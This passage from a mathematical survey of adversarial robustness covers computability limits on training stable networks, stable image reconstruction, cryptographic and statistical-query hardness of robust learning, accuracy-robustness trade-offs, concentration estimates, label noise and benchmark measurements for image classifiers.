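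A network with such a near-minimal cost always exists. But for every randomised algorithm and every probability $p$ below 1/2, there are uncountably many training sets on which the algorithm's answer is wrong by at least $1/4-3t/4$ with probability above $p$.

The proof uses the striped data, in which the labels alternate along the first coordinate and the second coordinate is $\delta$ for label 1 and 0 for label 0. With 33 such points and any positive $\delta$, however small, some network with ten hidden units fits every label, so the outputs of any near-minimiser are within $t$ of the labels. If $\delta$ is zero, every such network is off by at least 1/2 at some point. The correct answers in the two cases therefore differ by at least $1/2-t$.

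With $\delta=0$, the algorithm stops after reading the coordinates to some finite precision, say $2^{-50}$. The same approximations would be valid for $\delta=2^{-60}$, so the algorithm would return the same answer. That answer is wrong by at least $1/4-t/2$ in one of the two cases.

Random choices do not help, because the algorithm's answers have the same distribution in both cases and no single answer is close enough to both correct ones. The two success probabilities therefore add up to at most 1. A randomised algorithm may occasionally read further than usual, so the proof uses a $\delta$ small enough to make this unlikely. This is why the failure probability can be any number below 1/2.

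Greater computing power makes no difference, because the algorithm lacks information about $\delta$. Bastounis and colleagues note that the theorem still holds for an algorithm that can recognise every local minimum, or that receives a near-minimiser for each approximate training set it reads.

### Fitting without stability

This theorem compares outputs only at the training examples and includes no perturbation radius, so it is about fitting the training set, not stability. When $\delta$ is tiny and positive, every ten-unit network that fits the 33 points fails under some change of size $\delta$, so an algorithm that solved this problem would return an unstable network.

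The failure is also less serious than it sounds. An algorithm that ignores the inputs and returns the true labels is correct for every positive $\delta$. It fails only at $\delta=0$, where the answer counted as correct is the output of a network that makes mistakes. If we exclude $\delta=0$, an algorithm can keep reading the inputs until it detects that the second coordinate is not zero, and then build a network that outputs approximately $x_2/\delta$.

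A larger architecture also removes the difficulty. On this data, an algorithm can compute the stable 64-unit bump network once it has read the first coordinate precisely enough to separate the stripes. The problem here therefore comes from requiring an architecture that is too small.

The theorem's assumption about inputs does not hold for digital images, whose pixels are integers that software can read exactly. With exact inputs, a fixed ReLU architecture and squared error, finitely many polynomial inequalities determine whether any weights reach a given loss. Alfred Tarski found a general method for solving such problems, so weights with near-minimal loss can be computed in principle, but the method is far too slow for real networks.

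*Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves a related limit for a network with one hidden layer: no algorithm can perfectly minimise the loss by approximating the best weights. The proof does not rule out approximating the function that those weights produce.

### Reconstructing images

In medical imaging, a network may return an image rather than a label. A scanner takes $m$ measurements $y=Ax+e$ of an image $x$ with $N>m$ pixels, where the matrix $A$ describes the scanner and $e$ is noise. The network has to recover $x$ from $y$, and it is stable if a small change in $y$ causes only a small change in the recovered image.

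Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021), in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, studied networks that reproduce the solutions of standard optimisation problems, such as minimising

$$\lambda\|x\|_1+\|Ax-y\|_2$$

where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute pixel values and favours images with few non-zero entries. For any whole numbers $K\ge3$ and $L\ge1$, they constructed a class of problems for which accurate networks exist but the accuracy an algorithm can reach is limited:

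- No algorithm can compute a network correct to $K$ digits for the whole class, and no randomised one can do so with probability above 1/2.
- Some algorithm reaches $K-1$ digits, but every such algorithm needs arbitrarily many training data.
- Some algorithm reaches $K-2$ digits with only $L$ training samples.

An example with two pixels shows how accuracy can break down. Suppose we minimise $|x_1|+|x_2|$ subject to $a_1x_1+a_2x_2=1$. If $a_1=1$ and $a_2$ is slightly smaller, the solution is $(1,0)$. If the values are swapped, it is $(0,1)$. An algorithm has to stop reading $a_1$ and $a_2$ at some precision. If the inputs can also be $a_1=a_2=1$, it may stop before it can tell the two cases apart, and its answer is then at least about 0.71 away from one of the two solutions. If the measurement on the right-hand side of the constraint is 0.001 instead of 1, this error shrinks to about 0.0007,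 so the breakdown can occur at any digit. The algorithm can still approximate the minimum value of $|x_1|+|x_2|$ as closely as we like, but not the point where the minimum occurs.

Colbrook's *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks* reports a test with 20 unknowns, 19 measurements and 8,000 training samples. For problem classes with $K=1$, 3 and 6, a trained network had errors of 0.3, 0.003 and 0.000003. Increasing the precision of the inputs from $2^{-10}$ to $2^{-30}$ barely changed these errors. All three lie between $10^{-K}$ and $10^{-(K-1)}$, as the theorem predicts.

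An error in the sixth digit would not matter to a radiologist, but an error in the first could ruin the image. The theorem gives a hard class for each $K$, but it does not show which $K$, if any, applies to a real scanner. A scanner also has one known matrix $A$, and *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (2022) points out that an algorithm may exist for one fixed problem even if no single algorithm works for all problems of the same dimensions.

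### When an algorithm can compute a stable reconstruction

If two images differ by 1 but their measurements differ by only 0.01, any method that recovers both images accurately must amplify that difference a hundredfold. In that case, no network can be both accurate and stable, however we compute it. Stable recovery requires that the images of interest have clearly different measurements.

Colbrook and colleagues turned a condition of this kind into an algorithm for images that have few large coefficients when written as sums of wavelets, which are small wave-like patterns at different scales. If the scanner matrix never maps two such images to nearly the same measurements, in a precise sense, the algorithm constructs a network called a FIRENET. A FIRENET with a number of layers proportional to $n$ has an error of at most a constant times $\eta+e^{-n}$, where $\eta$ accounts for the measurement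 noise and how far the image is from having only a few large coefficients. Each extra correct digit therefore takes a fixed number of additional layers, until $\eta$ dominates the error.

*Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* also compares FIRENETs with AUTOMAP, a trained network for magnetic resonance imaging. A search for harmful perturbations found some that completely deformed AUTOMAP's reconstruction. The same kind of search, with more tuning, found perturbations that caused errors in the FIRENET's reconstruction at most on the order of the perturbation's size. In another test, a network trained on noisy measurements of ellipses was fairly stable but almost erased a small detail of a kind absent from its training images.

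Finite precision also limits networks that report uncertainty. An interval network is a pair of networks that give a lower and an upper bound around each pixel of a reconstruction network's output. Suppose the training set contains two different images. If their measurements are identical, the interval has to cover both images, but if the measurements differ slightly, the best interval for each image has zero width. An algorithm that reads the measurements to finite precision may be unable to distinguish these cases.

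For every non-zero scanner matrix that loses information, there are families of training sets on which no algorithm can always approximate the best interval networks, even if it starts with an optimal reconstruction network. The unavoidable error can be nearly 1/16 for images of length at most 1. The algorithm's output may indicate certainty when two images fit the measurements, or uncertainty when only one does. A designer could at least avoid false certainty, the more dangerous mistake, by treating nearly equal measurements as equal.

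### Enough data but not enough time

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, argued that adversarial examples may be so hard to eliminate because algorithms that could eventually find a stable network would take too long to run.

They first showed that the amount of data is often not the main obstacle. If one of $M$ candidate classifiers is robust, a number of examples proportional to $\ln M$ is enough to find one that is nearly as robust. For $2^d$ candidates, the number of examples is proportional to $d$. But the learner in this proof tests every candidate, which takes time exponential in $d$.

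They then constructed a task where learning robustly takes exponential time for any statistical-query algorithm. Such an algorithm uses only averages of chosen functions over the data distribution, each given with a small error, and never individual examples. Most common learning methods are of this kind, including gradient descent, which uses average gradients. Adversarial training also averages gradients, but at perturbed examples.

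The task relies on distributions with matching low-order moments. For example, one variable could be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and another could be 0 with probability 2/3 and $\sqrt3$ or $-\sqrt3$ with probability 1/6 each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, the same as a standard Gaussian, yet every possible value of one is at least 0.73 from every possible value of the other. Bubeck and colleagues use slightly blurred pairs of this kind that match the Gaussian in many more moments.

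Each class follows one of the two distributions along a few hidden directions in $d$-dimensional space and is Gaussian in all perpendicular directions. A learner that knows the hidden directions can separate the classes with a robust classifier. Without this knowledge, a learner must consider exponentially many possible choices of directions, and any single query can detect only a tiny share of them. It therefore needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers are so precise that estimating them from data would take exponentially many examples.

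The final step adds one coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number $\rho$ for the other. A linear classifier can use this coordinate, so the task becomes easy to learn without an adversary. An adversary with a perturbation radius above $\rho$ can erase the difference, as in the striped data, and the learner then has to find the hidden directions.

The stable classifier in this task withstands only modest perturbations, whose size can be almost of order $\sqrt{\ln d}$, while the inputs have length of order $\sqrt d$. Ignoring constants, these are less than 4 and 1,000 when $d$, the number of coordinates, is a million. The result also does not cover algorithms that examine individual examples, such as the nearest-neighbour rule. Bubeck and colleagues believe that the task is hard for these too. In 2018, the only problems they knew of that were exponentially hard for statistical-query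 algorithms but could be solved quickly by other methods involved linear equations over finite fields.

### Hiding a key in the data

Cryptography can extend the result to every efficient algorithm under a standard assumption. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), one class consists of random bits and the other of bits from a pseudorandom generator. Only someone who knows the factors of a large number can efficiently tell the two apart. In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) noticed that the known efficient classifier withstands only a constant number of flipped bits, because it must try every possible flip.

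Their own construction withstands many more. It needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography is already based on the assumption that these exist. One can use a one-way function to build a function $F_k$ that maps a bit string $x$ to a single bit using a secret key $k$. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish $F_k$ from a random function.

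The first bit of each input is its label. The remaining bits encode a random $x$ followed by $F_k(x)$ for class 0 or $1-F_k(x)$ for class 1. The encoding uses an error-correcting code that can recover this message after an adversary has flipped an eighth of the encoded bits.

Without an adversary, the first bit is enough to classify every input. Someone with the key can classify inputs even after many bits have been flipped, by decoding the message, computing $F_k(x)$ and comparing it with the last bit of the message. These steps take a moderate number of logical operations, and a ReLU network can perform each operation on bits with a few units, so a robust network of moderate size exists. But once the adversary has overwritten the first bit, a learner without the key has to predict $F_k$ on new strings, and no efficient learner can do this noticeably better than guessing.

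The data still contain enough information to identify the key. Suppose the key has 128 bits. A wrong key matches 200 examples with probability of about $2^{-200}$, so it is very unlikely that any of the $2^{128}$ possible keys fits except the correct one. But testing them all at a billion billion keys per second would take about ten trillion years. The voting learners that need few examples for any distribution do not avoid this computation, because they have to minimise robust training error, which here means finding the key.

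Degwekar and colleagues also give a task in which the learner can generate new examples of both classes but still cannot classify perturbed ones. The classes are two sets of codewords that differ by flipping every bit, and the adversary adds random errors. In another variation, a robust classifier exists but no efficient one does, because the secret function is too hard for any efficient classifier to compute. This result does not need a cryptographic assumption.

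### Whether ordinary data are this hard

All of these tasks have, by design, a hidden stable feature and an added fragile one that is easy to learn. Photographs may not have this structure. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn call proving hardness for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis, and note that nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images is.

Degwekar and colleagues prove that any task in which an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn can be used to build a one-way function. After the adversary perturbs both classes, the robust classifier can still tell them apart, so the two perturbed distributions are very different, but no efficient learner can distinguish them. Such a pair of distributions is enough to construct a one-way function. If the task has some further properties, it also yields a weak form of public-key encryption.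 Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if image classification yielded such tools, and they suggest that for natural tasks an efficient method of learning a robust classifier exists but nobody has found it yet.

This argument is weaker than it may seem. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so the converse does not contradict their beliefs. The argument also uses a definition of hardness that Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge is strict, in which a single efficient adversary must reduce every efficient learner to guessing. Recognising digits does not meet this definition, since adversarial training already works well on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the best defence that Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn cited in 2018 stayed below 50% accuracy even for very small perturbations. A task on which no efficient learner can exceed 50% accuracy could be a serious problem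 without producing any cryptography.

In these theorems, "efficient" means only that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, so an algorithm that takes $d^{10}$ steps counts as efficient. A task that is easy in this sense can still be impractical for images with thousands of pixels.

For some structured data, an algorithm can provably find a stable solution. FIRENETs rely on images with few large wavelet coefficients. Min and Vidal's 2025 theorem relies on Gaussian clusters with perpendicular centres and an activation function that suits them. In both cases the designer knows what kind of structure to look for and builds it into the network, whereas in the hard tasks the learner cannot find the structure.

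## Whether real data force accuracy and stability apart

More resources or better methods could remove the obstacles posed by network size, training algorithms, sample numbers and computing time. But if the data distribution itself put accuracy and stability in conflict, the most accurate classifier would differ from the most stable one even with unlimited samples and computing power.

### One reliable feature and many fragile ones

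Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a distribution with such a conflict. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has $d+1$ features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}\;\;\,y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,1)$$

Suppose $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$. The first feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. Each of the other features is almost useless by itself, but their average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

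An adversary with an ℓ∞ radius of $2\eta=0.06$ can subtract $0.06y$ from every weak feature. This shifts their mean to $-0.03y$ and gives them exactly the distribution of the other class. A classifier that uses only their average is then right 0.1% of the time. The first feature is either 1 or −1, so shifting it by 0.06 does not change its sign.

No cleverer classifier can avoid the problem. On unaltered data, the first feature contradicts the weak ones in 5% of inputs, and the weak ones are then on the side of the true label. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore follow the first feature in at most a fifth of these cases. After the attack the contradiction occurs in 95% of inputs, and now the first feature is right. The classifier still follows it at most a fifth of the time, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. In general, a classifier with standard accuracy of at least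 $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

for any radius of at least $2\eta$. The bound covers every classifier, including the most accurate one, so more data cannot help. Using only the first feature gives 95% on both measures, and no classifier has a higher robust accuracy at this radius.

Training can at least reach that compromise. For $\eta\ge4/\sqrt d$ and $p\le0.975$, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a standard linear method given the whole distribution gets over 99% standard accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the adversarial loss instead makes both standard and robust accuracy equal to $p$, for any radius below 1.

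In the similar-looking Gaussian classes of Schmidt and colleagues, the radius was well below the typical class mean, and more training examples restored robustness. Here the radius is at least twice the mean of every weak feature, so an adversary can reverse all of them.

In linear classifiers for MNIST digits, Tsipras and colleagues found that standard training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, but adding the weaker pixels raised its standard accuracy and lowered its robustness. This matches the theory, but a linear classifier can use a pixel in only a few ways, and a nonlinear one might not have the same trade-off.

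Human vision seems to prove that a classifier of photographs can be both accurate and stable. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people make more errors than trained networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. If so, human vision would also give up some accuracy for stability.

### Distances between classes in image data sets

Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label, using pixel values between 0 and 1. The data sets included SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet's classes. The last column of the table gives half the smallest of these distances between training images, which is the largest radius at which any classifier could be stable and correct on all of them.

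| Data set | Usual radius $\varepsilon$ | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

Yang and colleagues left a few images out of these figures. In SVHN, for example, they excluded three of the 73,257 training images. Two were copies of the same image with different labels, and the third was very noisy.

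In every data set the classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so some classifier is correct and stable on all the remaining images. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They point out that the classes are not separated in the distribution used by Tsipras and colleagues, because Gaussian features can take any value and the first feature sometimes has the wrong sign.

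The measurement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a finite sample from that distribution would also pass the test. In a sample of 50,000 inputs drawn with the values used above, two inputs with different labels differ randomly in 10,000 features, and the largest of these differences is almost certainly above 4 for every such pair. That is more than 60 times the radius of 0.06, yet no classifier with 99% standard accuracy can exceed 19% robust accuracy on new inputs. The adversary only needs to reach inputs that the other class could just as easily have produced, whether or not they were sampled, and in high dimensions a sample contains almost none of them.

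Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only samples and that the underlying classes may lie closer together. They expect such close images to be rare because none appeared in the test sets, but none would appear in the Gaussian example either. They also cite estimates that the lowest possible robust error on standard data sets is zero for typical radii. Estimates of this kind that treat the sample as the whole distribution can also miss close images that the sample doesn't contain.

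In Yang and colleagues' training experiments, an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 93% on the training images and 44% on the test images, so poor generalisation accounted for much of its robust error. They then combined dropout, which switches off random units during training, with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output within the radius. On SVHN, adding dropout raised standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Because both rose, the original network cannot have been at a limit set by the data, but the experiment does not show where that limit is.

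### How far robustness moves the decision boundary

When classes touch or overlap, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, but it can be small. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compared the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible standard error, with the classifier of any form that has the lowest possible robust error at radius $\varepsilon$.

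On a line, we can calculate the difference. Suppose that near the Bayes boundary at 0, class 1 has density $a+b_1x$ and class 0 has density $a-b_0x$. A classifier with its boundary at $t$ makes robust errors on class 0 inputs above $t-\varepsilon$ and on class 1 inputs below $t+\varepsilon$. The total is smallest when the two densities at those points are equal, which gives

$$t=\varepsilon\,\frac{b_0-b_1}{b_0+b_1}$$

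The boundary therefore moves by less than $\varepsilon$, and does not move if the classes are symmetric. The standard error rises by $(b_0+b_1)t^2/2$, which is of order $\varepsilon^2$, because the inputs that change label are nearly ambiguous.

Morris and colleagues prove that in any number of dimensions the boundary moves by at most order $\varepsilon$ if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if it has corners. A calculation in the plane explains the square root. Cutting a corner off to depth $h$ changes the label on an area of order $h^2$, where the class densities differ by about $h$, so it adds about $h^3$ to the standard error. It also shortens the boundary by about $h$. Each unit of boundary adds about $\varepsilon$ to the robust error, so the shorter boundary saves about $h\varepsilon$. The cut lowers the robust error as long as $h^3<h\varepsilon$, or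 $h<\sqrt\varepsilon$.

The theorem assumes that inputs can occur everywhere and that the difference between the class densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. It is consistent with the conflict that narrow strips forced in the model of Zhang, Peng and Yang, because the worst distribution in that model could have narrower strips for smaller radii, while Morris and colleagues fix the distribution before they shrink the radius.

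The same difference explains why the bound of Tsipras and colleagues can be so much worse. Their bound holds for all classifiers, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear ones. It requires a radius of at least $2\eta$. If we keep the distribution and reduce the radius from 0.06 to 0.003, the conflict almost disappears, because a classifier that averages the weak features then has a robust accuracy of 99.7%.

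Whether accuracy and stability conflict for images therefore depends on whether the usual perturbation radii are small compared with the features that separate the classes. The theorem can't be used to determine this, because its constant for smooth boundaries grows in proportion to the dimension $d$. At $d=3{,}072$ and $\varepsilon=0.031$, with the other constants set to 1, it allows a shift of 95, although pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

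Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite samples. It requires roughly $\varepsilon^{-3d/2}$ examples for boundaries with corners, and slightly more than $\varepsilon^{-2d}$ for the stronger bound on smooth boundaries. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ in three dimensions, that is about 32,000 and one million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. For images, both numbers have thousands of digits.

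### Why small error regions can be close to most inputs

High-dimensional geometry could also cause instability, even if the classes are far apart, because the isoperimetry behind the law of robustness limits how far most inputs can be from a given region.

On a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has size $1/\sqrt n$. If a classifier is wrong only on the cap where the first coordinate exceeds $2.33/\sqrt n$, it is wrong on about 1% of the sphere. At most other points the first coordinate is close to zero, so they are only about $2.33/\sqrt n$ from an error.

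For $n=3{,}072$, if the misclassified points form a cap covering 1% of the unit sphere, the average distance from a random point to the cap is 0.042, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. If the cap covers only a millionth of the sphere, the average distance is 0.086, so reducing the error rate by a factor of 10,000 only roughly doubles the distance. No other region of the same size has a larger average distance than a cap.

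Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved an upper limit on the average distance from a point to the nearest error for any classifier of points on two concentric spheres. The limit depends on the classifier's error rate. They then trained 60 networks of three architectures on spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. Each network's average distance was close to the limit for its error rate.

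One ReLU network that classified points on two concentric spheres made no errors on 20 million random test points, but a search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. This short distance is less surprising given that the spheres are only 0.3 apart, so no classifier can have a margin above 0.15 on both. However, a perfect classifier would make no errors on the inner sphere itself, where these errors lie.

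The theorem assumes that the classifier makes some errors, and on these data more training examples can remove them. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network whose units square their inputs, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. Trained on 50 million fresh examples, it learned a boundary that separates the spheres perfectly. Trained on a fixed set of one million, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length, and the network still misclassified some points on the spheres.

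Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, replaced the assumption about errors with one about how widely each class spreads. Let $V$ be the highest density of a class on the sphere, relative to the uniform density. If the classifier assigns at most half the sphere to that class, the share of its inputs that are both correctly labelled and stable at radius $\varepsilon$, measured along the surface, is at most

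$$V\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

Two classes that each fill half the sphere evenly have $V=2$. For $n=3{,}072$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, at most three inputs in ten million are then safe. More data cannot change this because the classes touch along their whole border.

But realistic classes can have an enormous $V$. In 3,072 dimensions, the points within 60 degrees of a given direction make up less than $10^{-190}$ of the sphere. A class confined to that region has $V$ above $10^{190}$, so the bound no longer excludes anything.

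Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result for the cube of images with pixel values from 0 to 1. Their result also applies only if a class spreads over much of the cube. At the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 (0.031) often used for CIFAR-10, the basic bound gives no information, even for two classes that fill the cube evenly. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the data distribution, not the dimension, is the main cause of adversarial examples.

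Concentration can also affect the weights instead of the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations to prove that convolutional ReLU networks with random weights have adversarial examples at any constant depth, however wide they are. Because these networks are untrained, the result does not show that the data prevent a stable network.

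### Measuring concentration in images

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extended the argument from spheres to any concentrated distribution. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share $\alpha$ of inputs. If it has to match the true rule everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of an input, as in the bit-flipping results, its robust error is at least

$$h(\alpha,\varepsilon)=\min\big\{\mathbb P(E_\varepsilon):\ \mathbb P(E)\ge\alpha\big\}$$

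where $E$ is any region and $E_\varepsilon$ contains every input within $\varepsilon$ of it. On a high-dimensional sphere $h$ is close to 1 even for small $\alpha$. For images its value has to come from measurement.

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched for regions that contain a share $\alpha$ of the images and gain as few additional images as possible when expanded by $\varepsilon$. For ℓ∞ changes, they covered dense clusters of images with boxes and used everything outside the boxes as the region. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) instead used half-spaces, each containing all points on one side of a flat boundary. The table shows the share of held-out images in each expanded region.

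| Data set | $\alpha$ | ℓ∞ radius | With boxes | With half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 5% | 0.3 | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| SVHN | 5% | 0.01 | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

If any region gains little, $h$ must be small, so the lower figure in each row is the better estimate. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the minimum robust error that concentration forces on a classifier with 5% standard error is between 5% and about 6.3%.

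Trained networks do much worse than the estimated limits. Mahloujifar and colleagues compared their estimates with the robust error of adversarially trained networks that had similar standard error. On CIFAR-10, the network's robust error was 53%, against an estimate of 29%. On MNIST, the figures were 10.7% and 8.3%, but the half-space estimate indicated that the network was further from the limit than this small gap suggested.

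Prescott and colleagues also tested their method on Gaussian data, where the exact answer is known. With $\alpha=50\%$ and a radius of one standard deviation, the method gave 84.18%, compared with the true 84.13%.

These estimates are more reliable than the separation distances in one respect, because they do not require any image to have a close neighbour in the sample. A half-space expanded by $\varepsilon$ is another half-space, so 30,000 held-out images are enough to estimate its share of the distribution to within a fraction of a percentage point.

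Half-spaces gain so little because images, unlike points on a sphere, vary much more in some directions than in others. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues found a half-space that contained 1% of the images and was at an ℓ2 distance of 6.6 from the average image. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3.

Concentration therefore does not explain the instability of current image networks. But the estimates do not use labels, so they also do not show that a stable classifier exists. They assume a true rule and let the classifier differ from it only inside the chosen region. If the true classes come within $\varepsilon$ of each other, an input change of at most $\varepsilon$ can change the label given by even a perfect copy of that rule, and $h$ does not include this instability.

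Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that a trained classifier would not make its errors in the regions that gain the least probability when expanded to include nearby inputs. For two Gaussian classes, such a region is a half-space far out on one side, deep inside a single class. Any reasonable classifier would label those inputs correctly and make its errors near the boundary between the classes.

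Zhang and Evans scored the uncertainty of each label in the CIFAR-10 test set using CIFAR-10H, which records labels from several people for each image. The score is 0 if everyone agrees with the assigned label, 1 if another label is equally popular and 2 if everyone chooses the same different label. The images that leading networks misclassified had much higher scores than random sets of images. When they allowed only error regions with similarly high scores, the estimated limits on robust accuracy became much lower.

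Ambiguous images may therefore explain more of the instability than concentration does. However, the required score comes from the errors of existing networks, so the lower limits apply only to classifiers that fail on the same kind of image. A better classifier might not fail on those images.

### Fitting wrong labels

Wrong labels in the training data can make a network unstable even if the true classes are far apart. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) connects this instability to interpolation, which means fitting every training label, including the wrong ones. A network that interpolates gives the wrong answer at each mislabelled example, so nearby inputs that it classifies correctly are unstable. As the sample grows, mislabelled examples appear in more places.

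A simple model shows how fast this happens. Suppose the inputs form 1,000 equally likely groups, each with a single true label and a diameter of at most $\varepsilon$, and a random 1% of training labels are wrong. After $n$ examples, the expected share of groups that contain a wrong label is about

$$1-e^{-0.01\,n/1000}$$

This is 39% for 50,000 examples and over 99% for 500,000. Every input in such a group is within $\varepsilon$ of a point that the network mislabels, so these figures are also lower bounds on the expected robust error. The standard error can stay close to zero because the network may be wrong only in a tiny neighbourhood of each mislabelled example.

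More generally, suppose $N$ groups of this size cover the inputs, each group has probability at least $q$, and a share $\nu$ of the labels are wrong. Then

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(N/p)}{\nu q}$$

examples are enough to put a wrong label in every group with probability at least $1-p$. Unlike the law of robustness, this argument does not depend on the network's size.

Here, more data worsen the conflict between stability and fitting the training labels, but stability does not conflict with accuracy on new inputs. A classifier that gives each group its most common label does not fit the errors, and with enough data it is both accurate and stable.

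For images, the frequency of wrong labels matters less than how close the mislabeled images are to other images. Exact duplicates with conflicting labels, like the one in SVHN, guarantee some error but are very rare. They give only a minimum for the error rate, because most mislabeled images have no duplicate.

Yang and colleagues' distances are more informative, because they used the labels as recorded, including any wrong ones. If a mislabelled training image were within $\varepsilon$ of a correctly labelled test image from its true class, the smallest distance between differently labelled images would be at most $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10 that distance is 0.220, seven times the usual radius, and on SVHN it is more than three times the radius. At current sample sizes, a network could therefore fit every wrong label in these data sets and still be stable at all the test images. If wrong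 labels do make trained networks unstable at test images, it is because the networks give the wrong answer much farther from each mislabelled image than fitting its label requires.

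## Experiments that vary the amount of data, model size and compute

If robust accuracy is low because models have too little data, too few parameters or too little compute, increasing these should raise it. Researchers have tested this on image classifiers since 2018, usually at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Robust accuracy has risen a lot on both data sets, but it is hard to tell which shortage had kept it low.

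### Fitting the training set under attack

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a wide residual network, a type of convolutional network, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The network learned to classify all the training images correctly, even under attack. On test images, its standard accuracy was about 87% but its robust accuracy was only 47%, the best published figure at the time. The network size and training method were therefore sufficient to make the network stable on the training images, but this stability did not carry over to new ones. On MNIST, the same approach gave a robust accuracy of about 90% on test images, close to the figure for training images.

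Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of the training data of different sizes. On SVHN, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy reached its maximum. The Gaussian model predicts this pattern, but so does any other explanation in which a stable boundary is harder to find than an accurate one.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point in training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images, which they called robust overfitting. Stopping at the best point matched nearly all the improvements that later training algorithms had claimed. An experiment that adds data therefore has to control when training stops. Otherwise, researchers may attribute a gain to the extra data that earlier stopping would also have produced.

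### Attacks give only an upper limit

Researchers estimate robust accuracy by attacking each test image and counting the images on which every attack fails. A better attack might succeed on some of these, so the count is an upper limit. Certificates give a lower limit, because the network may be stable at some images that have no certificate.

The choice of attack can change measured robust accuracy as much as a new training method does. Rice and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 58% for one CIFAR-10 network. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists the same network at 53.4% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks.

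Even AutoAttack can be too weak to measure stability accurately. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack for a CIFAR-10 network modified with MeanSparse, a method applied after training. That would be a record, but Croce and colleagues list the modified network at 73.1%, below the 73.7% of the same architecture without the modification. Croce and colleagues also accept results from attacks designed for a particular defence, which probably explains the difference. If so, the modification made the network harder to attack without making it more stable.

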